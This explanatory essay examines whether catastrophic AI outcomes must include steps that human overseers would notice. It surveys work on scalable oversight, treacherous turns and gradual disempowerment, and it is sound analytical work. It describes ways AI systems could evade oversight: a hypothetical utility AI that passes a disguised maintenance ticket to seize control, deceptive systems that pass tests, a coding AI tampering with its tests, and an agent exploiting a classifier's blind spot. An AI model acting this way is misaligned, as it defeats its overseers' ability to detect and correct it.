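# Whether catastrophic AI outcomes must pass through steps overseers would notice

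## What the question asks, and why it matters for oversight

AI oversight means reviewing what an AI system does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The overseer is the person who does this, alone or with the help of other AI systems. With simple systems, the job resembles ordinary quality control, as when a bilingual editor reads a machine translation and marks the mistakes. It gets harder when a system does work its overseer could not do, or works faster than anyone can read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives these two reasons why human supervision does not scale easily to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

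Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". An overseer in that position may be unable to tell whether a piece of work is good but still recognize that it is outrageous. For example, a hospital manager who cannot judge an AI's staffing plan will still object if the plan closes the emergency department.

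Whether that leftover ability is enough depends on what AI catastrophes look like while they are under way. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that it must not happen even once, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it in his 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes*. A conspicuous step is an action that the harm requires and that a competent overseer would find alarming on looking at it, such as seizing money or making dangerous materials. If every route to a catastrophe includes a conspicuous step, people who can catch blatant misbehaviour have a real defence against the worst outcomes, even if they are poor judges of everything else. If some routes include no such step, overseers could catch every blatant misdeed and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

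### Judging quality and catching blatant failures

Daniel Ziegler, who then led a research team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described two difficulties in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview published by Filan. The first is telling whether an action was good, and the second is making sure that the system never makes an irrecoverable mistake. Ziegler credits this distinction to Christiano.

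Telling whether an action was good matters because developers train AI systems on such judgements. Filan gave the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. The company wants to reward the robot for decisions that raise long-run profit, but people at Amazon can't make those decisions themselves and can't be sure they are evaluating them correctly. Ziegler replied that people could evaluate many such decisions reasonably well if they could look years ahead and nobody was optimising against the evaluation, but that usually neither condition holds. Training then feeds errors in evaluation back into the system. In a September 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a coding AI that tampers with the tests meant to check its code. The reward function misses the tampering, so training reinforces it.

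Several methods are meant to help with oversight. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators supervise other evaluators, starting from human judgement. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use, because open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers.

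Catching egregious failures requires much less of the overseer. An egregious failure is an output or action that is blatantly unacceptable, rather than just worse than it could be. *Trial without Error* (2017), which proposed having a person watch a learning system and block its worst actions, illustrates the difference with a car. The car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on the first day. The person watching only has to decide whether to block an action, and can block it when in doubt, without knowing the best route or which of two decent manoeuvres is better.

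Rejecting too many outputs could make an AI system less useful. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler's team measured this effect in a language model that continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, treating any newly introduced injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. A classifier scored each candidate sentence, and the language model kept producing candidates until one passed. The team could set the classifier's threshold very conservatively without much effect on the quality of the stories. This is encouraging, but an injury in a short story is among the easiest harms to recognise, and the language model was not trying to evade the classifier.

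The same experiment shows that catching blatant failures is the harder job when it has to be done nearly every time. Training the classifier on examples that had fooled it roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new one, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 without. A determined person could still find one in under an hour, and Ziegler called the results a little disappointing next to the "many nines" of reliability his team had hoped for. A defence against catastrophe can't allow the occasional mistakes that are acceptable when only average quality matters, and Carlsmith points out that nobody can watch an AI disempower humanity, then rewind and retrain it. Ziegler also worried that a good evaluation process may be too expensive to run all the time in deployment, in which case the system itself would have to get things right nearly every time.

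The definitions of catastrophe also differ. *Trial without Error* counts an action as catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, so by definition no catastrophic action can look fine to the overseer. Christiano defines catastrophe by how bad the event is, which allows for such actions. In *Learning with catastrophes*, he warns that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, so his model assigns the judging to a team of people and AI more competent than the system under training. The team's judgment then depends partly on whether its AIs are aligned, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the unverified alignment of overseeing AIs as a core research gap.

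*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Developers do apply control techniques to running agents. These safeguards are meant to hold even if the model deliberately tries to get around them, but they mostly target dangerous actions, not the overall quality of the work. Current oversight therefore depends a good deal on dangerous actions being recognisable.

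### Four claims inside "overseers would notice"

People who say that overseers would notice a catastrophe coming are usually making four claims at once.

1. Necessity: the harm cannot happen without a certain step.
2. Visibility: that step shows up somewhere an overseer looks, or could look.
3. Recognition: an overseer who sees the step understands that it is harmful.
4. Timely action: the recognition comes before the point of no return, and someone then acts on it.

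All four conditions must hold for noticing to prevent anything, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. A complete log of an agent's actions establishes visibility but is weak evidence of recognition, since the person reading an entry may not understand its significance. Recognition usually requires someone to have decided beforehand what would count as alarming. For this purpose, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that in theory would signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. An analyst with a poor list of indicators can miss signs of a loss of control even in excellent data.

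The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer correct course, whether or not they have noticed. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defines it as the day when those working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and argues that this day could come years before the milestones people usually watch for. Whether overseers can act in time therefore depends on how the detection lag compares with the time left before the damage becomes permanent. The detection lag is the time between an AI system's action and when the people responsible for the system learn of it.

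Recognising a danger early doesn't prevent it unless someone acts. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) applies this distinction to history in general, where some bungled responses to new phenomena were failures of detection and others were failures of action. The distinction also matters for warning shots, which are visible, survivable AI failures that show a danger before the unrecoverable version arrives. People disagree over whether one would come at all and whether governments or companies would respond. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that a useful one must come before the point of no return, which people might cross without realising it.

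### One utility, three failures

Imagine a large electricity utility where an AI system buys fuel and spare parts, schedules maintenance and drafts the investment plan. A few managers oversee it, helped by an AI assistant that flags unusual orders. They review every large payment and a sample of everything else, but they could not produce a better investment plan themselves.

In the flagrant version, the AI moves the utility's cash reserves into an outside account on a Friday night. The first three claims hold because the theft requires the transfer, the transfer appears in the ledger, and a manager can recognize it as theft without knowing anything about fuel markets. But the managers may not be able to act in time. If they open the ledger on Monday, the detection lag is about sixty hours, and the money may already be beyond recovery. The same lag would be harmless if the bank held large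 transfers for three days. Catching egregious failures is enough here, provided that someone looks soon and can stop the payment.

The dependence version takes six years and involves no theft. The AI makes thousands of purchasing and planning choices, each with a sound business case. It lets a contract with a local engineering firm lapse because another bid is cheaper. It recommends against replacing two planners who retire, since its forecasts have been better than theirs for some time, and it moves the stock records into a format that suits its own scheduling. A manager who checked any one of these choices would approve it, and might be right to. By the end, the utility can't run for a week without the AI. The necessity claim fails because the outcome didn't depend on any particular choice. Reversing one of them, or fifty, would leave the utility in much the same place. Overseers therefore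 have no single step to recognize. This is accumulative harm, which is serious harm built from many outputs or decisions, none of which looks unacceptable alone.

Many firms already can't run without their software, and that alone is not a catastrophe. The utility's dependence on the AI becomes seriously harmful when the utility wants to correct the AI or switch it off and cannot. By then it has passed the point of no return without anyone noticing, possibly on the day the last person who could schedule the power stations by hand left the company. Managers could have found out earlier by running the utility without the AI for a day each year. That would have tested the whole system, which reviewing outputs one at a time cannot do.

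Christiano describes a related case in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and what matters is average behaviour over a long time. Even there, he writes, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". The utility's managers are in a slightly different position, because they understand every piece and would approve it.

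The disguised version also has a decisive step. The AI files a maintenance ticket to update the settings on the protective equipment in every substation. The ticket looks like three hundred earlier ones, names an approved supplier, and falls in the usual maintenance window. An engineer approves it. The update locks the staff out of the manual controls, and the AI now decides who gets power. Necessity and visibility both hold, because the AI could not have seized control without this step and the ticket was on the engineer's screen. Recognition and timely action both fail, because everyone understands the ticket only a few hours later, when they can do nothing about it. If the AI had kept the update out of the log, visibility would have failed instead.

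If the AI behaved well for years because it was too weak to do otherwise, its later failure is a treacherous turn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and, once strong enough, strikes "without warning or provocation". The engineer did not look harder at the next ticket in large part because the previous three hundred were honest. When Filan raised a similar possibility, Ziegler answered that an AI which steers the world so that it can fail later is already behaving unacceptably, and that the oversight procedure has to catch it doing so. On this view the egregious failure happens earlier, during the preparation, but that helps only if someone can tell preparation from maintenance.

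### Who holds which position

The researchers Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah come closest to the view that catastrophe requires conspicuous steps. They argue that people would notice an AI grabbing power unless it was reasoning about how to avoid notice. Some technical work starts from a similar premise, such as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which assumes, as an example, a detector with a reasonable chance of catching all catastrophes.

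*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) both argue that harm can accumulate without any decisive event. Kasirzadeh describes institutions weakening, while Kulveit and colleagues describe humans losing influence over society. People do notice some of Kasirzadeh's small disruptions, such as cyberattacks and propaganda, but they don't notice where the disruptions lead together. Her account therefore only partly matches the utility's slow dependence.

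Bostrom and the researcher John Wentworth both expect overseers to miss the decisive step or understand it too late, but for different reasons. Bostrom's AI conceals its intentions. Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, argues in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) that a much smarter system need not conceal anything, because its overseers will not know which questions to ask. Shlegeris disagreed with him in the comments on that post, but his own claim allows that an AI thinking about what people will notice may well get past them. He is therefore closer to Bostrom than he first appears, and much of their disagreement is about how well such an AI could hide.

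A more familiar way to divide the field is between sudden takeover and gradual decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) puts Bostrom and Carlsmith on the sudden side and Kasirzadeh and Kulveit on the gradual one. This division doesn't settle who thinks overseers would notice. Carlsmith says he has in mind a recognisably violent event, in which anybody looking would see that something had gone horribly wrong. In the same talk, he says that AIs actively undermining people's safety efforts are probably the most concerning part of the problem. Overseers would see the takeover he describes once it happened, but they might miss the preparation for it. Christiano doesn't fit on one side, since *What failure looks like* contains one story of slow decline, with no agreed point at which people recognise the problem, and another in which systems look as innocuous as possible until people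 can no longer recover.

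## The view that serious harm needs steps an overseer would notice

The case for this view draws on four arguments, which different people have made for different purposes. They concern the materials and access that large harm requires, the complexity of catastrophic actions, how closely people watch for seizures of power, and how many defences institutions put between an AI's output and a disaster. Each may support the necessity claim, the visibility claim or both.

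### Large harm needs things that other people control

To make a pathogen or enrich uranium, software needs materials, machines, money and people to do physical work, and most of these belong to somebody. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would be harder for an AI than many people believe. The RAND study behind his article examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at that point. It could still do great damage if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

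The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). AI may lower some information barriers, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply skills that people learn through practice and rarely write down. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, a barrier that is even harder to get around.

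For these harms, the argument makes a good case that certain steps are necessary, but it does less to show who would see them. A supplier may see an order for dangerous materials without knowing that an AI placed it, while the AI's overseer may see only a routine purchase request. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and better tracking of dangerous materials, which suggests they don't think existing checks are good enough.

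Cyberattacks don't need physical materials. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites and search engines, and they expect under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. An attacker does need access that someone else controls, but can get it by exploiting an unknown flaw, without anyone approving a request.

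Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to the focus on weapons. It argues that an AI in control of a population could kill with low technology, as people have done in genocides, and would have no reason to hurry because humans would probably not regain control. On this view there is still a necessary step, but it is taking control rather than making a weapon. If this is right, watching purchases is useful only if they come before the loss of control, and a lot depends on whether people would notice that loss.

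### Catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by chance

The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for the assistant to suggest one by chance. A doomsday device, for example, works only if its designer gets many things right at once.

The same document illustrates how to estimate rare events with a hypothetical detector that calls an action catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 separate respects at once. If each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, so sampling billions of outputs would not turn up such an action.

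The Alignment Research Center uses the complexity argument to tell deliberate catastrophes from accidental ones. An AI that only pretends to be benign will occasionally fail to recognize a test and do something catastrophic. If this happens once in a trillion attempts, it is too rare for testers to come across, but still 10^28 times more likely than the accident in the calculation above. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore be badly wrong and still distinguish the deceptive system from the benign one.

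This argument is about where catastrophic actions come from. It doesn't show that an overseer would recognise one, and a complex plan is usually harder to read than a simple one. The Alignment Research Center's default proposal for a detector is a weaker, trusted AI that would get more time to think than the stronger system, could question that system and run experiments, and could flag anything it didn't understand. Even a low chance of recognising each catastrophic action would be enough to tell deceptive systems from benign ones. But if the stronger system knew of actions that the detector had no chance of recognising, it could take them while appearing benign. The center says it doesn't currently know how to build a detector with the necessary properties. When it wrote, its estimation methods also hadn't beaten existing baselines in experiments.

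Whether the argument applies depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example, and says that a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. Christiano, however, uses almost the same accident as his example of a catastrophe. Such an accident could easily happen by chance, for instance because of one bad sensor reading.

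Some much larger disasters may also be simple to set off, because people have already done the complicated part. For example, ordering the use of a nuclear arsenal doesn't take the years of engineering needed to build one. In Filan's interview, Ziegler said that a really intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, if it wanted to. An overseer would then have few chances to catch it.

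Training could also select for the harmful behaviour, so that it arises neither by chance nor by deliberate planning. *Trial without Error* gives a small example from the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird runs from a coyote. The researchers defined losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. A person blocked dangerous moves for the first few hours, and then a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After about 16 million frames, it found a way to do this that the classifier missed. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote.

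The agent need not have intended to fool anyone, since random exploration produced the behaviour and the score reinforced it. A person watching would probably have spotted it straight away, so the weakness was in the automated overseer. Losing a life in a video game is also a far simpler event than the ones the Alignment Research Center has in mind. Still, an AI that training has pushed towards harmful behaviour can reach outcomes much more often than calculations based on chance would predict.

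### People watch for seizures of power

Someone who loses power usually knows about it. A bank notices missing money, and a government notices when officials stop following its orders. People who would lose out have a strong reason to raise the alarm, which is why Shlegeris thinks an AI could gather power unnoticed only by hiding what it was doing.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor centre their analysis on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish from capability. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately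 shut it down and redesign it.

This is good evidence that people would see many seizures of power, but it doesn't show that an AI would have to seize anything. One condition in the RAND study was that the AI had been granted decision-making powers, and when people hand over power willingly, nobody has an obvious reason to complain. At the electricity utility described earlier, everyone could have seen the decision to let the AI handle purchasing, and they would have considered it an ordinary business decision.

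Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI systems do larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation" and say it makes the systems harder to understand and control. They expect companies to avoid going too far, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. That incentive should protect reasonably well against systems that perform badly, but much less against a system like the utility's, which got more responsibility because its forecasts were better than the planners'.

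Some people may also want the AI to have more power because they benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry a lot about concentration of power caused by people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. In such a case, the overseer might notice everything and not want to stop it.

### Institutions put many defences in the way

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI's output must pass several checks before it can cause a disaster. An organisation wouldn't give a system access to consequential decisions until the system had performed reliably in less critical settings, where one that lacked common sense or took commands too literally would fail. Existing financial controls and safety regulations provide further protection.

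Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend several measures from engineering and cybersecurity. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs for its task. Fail-safes return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers stop operations when a measurement passes a set threshold. Auditors can examine the system before deployment and periodically afterwards, while monitoring alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every action, because they think that person would usually approve actions without scrutinising them, or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

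The number of defences matters because harm has to get past all of them. If five independent checks each miss one harmful action in ten, together they miss one in 100,000. If they all miss the same actions, five checks are no better than one. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related concern about many applications relying on the same AI model, and compare the risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophically widespread data loss, though they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

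Some of these defences work even if nobody recognises the danger. A circuit breaker in a financial market stops trading when prices move too far, whatever the reason. Regulators introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Such defences strengthen the argument from institutions, because it doesn't have to rely entirely on alert overseers. But a circuit breaker has to measure something. It's easy to set a limit on the size of a payment, and much harder to set one on how dependent an organisation has become on an AI.

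The same essay describes several cases in which testing missed serious problems. A tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when the company validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help when the aim is to warn the doctor. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't anticipated. The chatbot at least failed where the consequences were small, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn about problems.

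Whether an overseer can recognise a harmful step depends partly on how much of the process they see. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing attack, an attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick targets and write personalised messages. None of these tasks is inherently malicious. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, and a person reviewing only that email would have the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend defences that act later in the attack, such as email filters that look for suspicious patterns and browsers that block malicious websites.

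Even harm that has already happened can be difficult to trace to its source. In transport, it is relatively easy to attribute harm to a faulty product, but research on the harms of social media recommendation algorithms remains inconclusive. Some uses of AI will probably resemble transport and others social media. The argument that institutions would notice harm is much weaker for the uses that resemble social media.

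More basically, testing systems at low stakes first can't rule out a treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers should address during development and deployment. They note that defenders can examine a system's internals, use AI to help detect deception and rely on safeguards outside the system.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that control without alignment is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly. Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become relative to the people overseeing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than humans working with AI assistance, which they say makes control much more tractable. If they're wrong, an AI might be able to get past several defences that looked independent to the people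 who designed them.

Some of the defences also don't exist yet. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call government efforts to build resilience underwhelming, where resilience means society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They had yet to see the US federal government take concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing requirements. The argument from institutions is therefore partly a description of how organisations work now and partly a recommendation about what they should build.

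### Training an AI on a judge's verdicts

If these arguments are right about some kinds of disaster, causing one always involves a decision that a competent judge would reject. *Learning with catastrophes* shows how developers could use such a judge to train an AI. Christiano considers an agent that acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. The judge reads transcripts and decides whether each one is catastrophic.

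A transcript should count as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The agent's observations are plausible, so that people have a right to expect it to handle them.

The first condition requires a bad decision somewhere in the transcript, so the judge will miss harm that accumulates without one. The second means the agent doesn't have to handle every bizarre situation someone could invent.

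The agent has no time to consult the judge while acting in the real world, where a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano measures performance by the probability of a catastrophe and by the total reward the agent earns if no catastrophe occurs. Without the second measure, an agent could often do well by never doing anything useful. The goal is to match the best policy under consideration that never makes a catastrophic decision.

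If the judge could answer unlimited questions, developers could run the following process before each episode:

1. Search over all possible environments, running the agent in each one to get a transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. Once the search finds no catastrophic transcripts, start the real episode.

Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process converges if the underlying learning algorithm is competent. The number of corrections is at most the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The judge can also label transcripts of events that never happened, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world.

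The search in step 1 is impractical because it grows exponentially. If an environment can respond in ten ways at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 possible sequences of responses. Christiano's more practical version replaces the full search with a second AI, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment and tries to get the agent to do something catastrophic. If the adversary succeeds, it gets a reward of +1 and the agent gets −1 for that transcript. If the adversary fails, it gets −1. The agent goes on to a real episode after a set number of consecutive games without a catastrophe. The hope is that if a good adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano says this approach has serious problems and doesn't think it can work on its own.

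Using a human judge can also take a long time. *Trial without Error* estimates the time by multiplying the time per label by the number of catastrophic examples needed and by the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones. For the game Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or nearly four and a half hours. The ratio was that low because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. Once an agent had learned to avoid it, the ratio rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. An overseer therefore has to watch a well-behaved agent for longer to collect examples of bad behavior. Christiano's invented transcripts could help with this, but only if someone, or some adversary, can invent the right ones.

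The experiments also used only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment, which the researchers call locally avoidable, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games. Other failures can't be prevented that late. In Pong, a player about to lose a point often can't save it, because the critical mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would then have to understand the game well enough to recognise that mistake, even if the eventual failure is obvious to anyone.

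In the comments on *Learning with catastrophes*, Rohin Shah asked whether this training was necessary. He suggested that even a fairly weak AI that accepted correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. The researcher Wei Dai replied that, without this training, an AI might appear to accept correction during training and then do something malign after deployment, and Shah agreed.

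Shah also objected to the assumption in Christiano's model that some policies never lead to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. This can't be true if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, because some possible environment would produce a catastrophic outcome regardless of what the agent does. The agent would then fail even if it made no mistakes. For the assumption to hold, either there must be limits on what the environment can do, or the judge has to take the agent's actions into account.

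Another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's judge receives actions as well as observations. Shah replied that he was asking how such a judge would have to work in practice. He suspected that it would have to assess whether someone could have known that the agent's actions would cause something bad. The method would then aim to prevent only the catastrophes that someone could have foreseen.

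This raises the question of who must be able to foresee the harm. In the earlier example of the disguised maintenance ticket, the AI knew that the update would lock the staff out, but the engineer could not tell this from the ticket. Because a powerful system's catastrophic action may look harmless to a human judge, Christiano assigns the judging to a more competent team of people and AI. The team also needs a solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how to ensure that an overseer knows enough about why a system acted as it did to evaluate the action properly.

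This is much more demanding than recognising blatant failures, because the overseer has to be more capable than the system.

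## The view that harm can build up from outputs that each look acceptable

In 2016, Christiano proposed a training method that needs a judge who can point to a bad decision in the record of what an AI did. In 2019, he described how things could go permanently wrong without any decision that such a judge would identify as bad.

### Optimising for what people can measure

The first part of *What failure looks like* distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Among Christiano's other examples, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control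 over resources.

Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it should improve faster at goals that are easy to measure than at goals that are not. Institutions already favour measurable goals. Christiano expects AI to strengthen that tendency until systems pursuing simple targets shape society more than people's discussions about the future they want.

At first the measurable target, or proxy, may work well. A police force might reward its AI for fewer complaints and for residents who say they feel safe. The AI might begin with real improvements, such as sending patrols to streets with many burglaries. Once it has used those up, the remaining ways to raise the score include hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Christiano expects policing to end up creating a false sense of security, partly by coercing and manipulating citizens. He expects investors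 who try to use their profits to change the world to end up surrounded by advisers who only persuade them that they have. He also expects legislation optimised to look as if it solves problems to eventually make those problems harder for people to perceive.

Christiano thinks people would notice some of this and fix it for a while by choosing better proxies and restricting the worst manipulation. But he expects the repairs to become too complex for people to work out, so AI would take over designing them and people would judge the results by another measurable target. If the city in the police example found out about the suppressed complaints, it might ask a second AI to redesign the complaints system and judge the result by a yearly survey of public trust. The second AI could raise the survey score without getting any more complaints through. Eventually, large repairs would also meet resistance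 from the many systems whose targets they threatened.

Christiano says there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone badly wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem and support reforms, but the reforms would mostly be poorly targeted. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the changes would look like ordinary corporate lobbying.

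Some outputs in Christiano's story, such as the corporations' eventual extortion and theft, would be unacceptable to any competent overseer who saw them. By that stage, though, overseers get their information from systems that score well by making things look good. The necessity claim fails early in the story, and visibility and recognition fail by the end. Someone could expose the police AI by going door to door and counting burglaries, so the story works only if such independent checks become too weak or too rare to matter. Christiano gives reasons to expect this but no evidence, and he presents the story as a picture of how failure might look. The post's second part, about AI systems that deliberately seek influence, is closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

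### Small disruptions that combine

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. In the decisive kind, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or permanently reduces humanity's potential. In the accumulative kind, a series of less severe disruptions weakens society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

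She explains how disruptions combine using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and may grow along the way. For example, a failed power station can overload others, and one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Past a threshold, a small further disturbance can change how the whole system behaves.

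Kasirzadeh's decisive scenario has a single superintelligence with reach into almost everything. In her accumulative scenario, many separate AI systems each disrupt their own cluster of institutions, and the clusters then disrupt each other. As the damage builds up, society gets worse at correcting it. For example, a country that needs six months to recover from a serious cyberattack could cope with one attack a year indefinitely. If attacks came every four months, each one would come before the country had recovered from the last, and the country could collapse even though no attack was worse than those it used to survive.

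Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack infrastructure. Deepfakes and propaganda have made public discussion nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts, riots spread, and governments can't organise a joint response because few people trust each other or the information they receive. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

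An overseer who caught the AI preparing the attack on the grids could have prevented this collapse. But society would still have been fragile, and Kasirzadeh allows for other shocks, including ones from outside. Catching blatant failures would reduce the number of disruptions, but it wouldn't show how close society was to the threshold.

She answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

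The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to monitor them better. She proposes central oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system. She accepts that researchers still have to identify the early signs that a threshold is near.

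### Societies that stop needing people

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't need a trigger. Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems have needed human work and thought to function, which has given them an incentive to keep people fed, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

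In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for human labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want, so firms make those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into others, but AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would then lose business to firms that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for work they expected AI to take over, leaving employers with even fewer alternatives to AI.

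Harm of this kind could look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case where people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs spread through people, so those that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear along with those communities. But an AI that can write, select and pass on cultural material doesn't need healthy human communities to spread it. It could also find ways to exploit people's psychological weaknesses faster than people learned to resist.

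States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and fears a coup or an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing and defence would need its citizens even less.

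Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these three systems to correct another can make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty for people whose wages disappear. But citizens then depend on a government that no longer relies on them for money. Similarly, a state with the power to block harmful AI-made culture also has more power over what people think of the state. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profits on lobbying and publicity, as the tobacco industry did, and win looser rules that increase their profits further.

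*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's use of language models, describes one way harm could start to build up from acceptable outputs. Teams of people and AI might express values that differ systematically from those of people working alone, yet win business because they are more efficient. Every AI involved could do exactly what its user asked, so an overseer looking for misconduct would see competent work instead.

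The historical evidence for this account is uneven. The record of rentier states suggests that governments listen less when they need their citizens less, but these states still employ human officials and soldiers. No state has yet stopped needing people entirely, so the most serious part of the prediction goes well beyond any known case.

### A model with no moment of handover

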